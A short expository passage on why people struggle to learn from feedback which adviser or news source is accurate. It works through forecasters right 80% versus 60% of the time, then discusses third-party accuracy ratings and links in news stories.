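It also takes longer to learn from feedback which adviser is better when the gap in accuracy is smaller than that between a chatbot that is always right and one that is always wrong. Suppose one forecaster is right 80% of the time and another 60%. After five independent forecasts each, the better forecaster will have more correct forecasts only about 64% of the time, and the worse one will be ahead about 14% of the time. If each forecast takes ten years to resolve, people will have to choose between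 the forecasters before either has a useful record.

People can sometimes rely on someone else's tests of accuracy, as participants did when Cillo and colleagues told them how accurate each source of advice was. News stories have no equally simple score. Links to the original reports reassured readers in Toff and Simon's experiment, but a false story can also include links, and readers can use them to judge its accuracy only if they open them.
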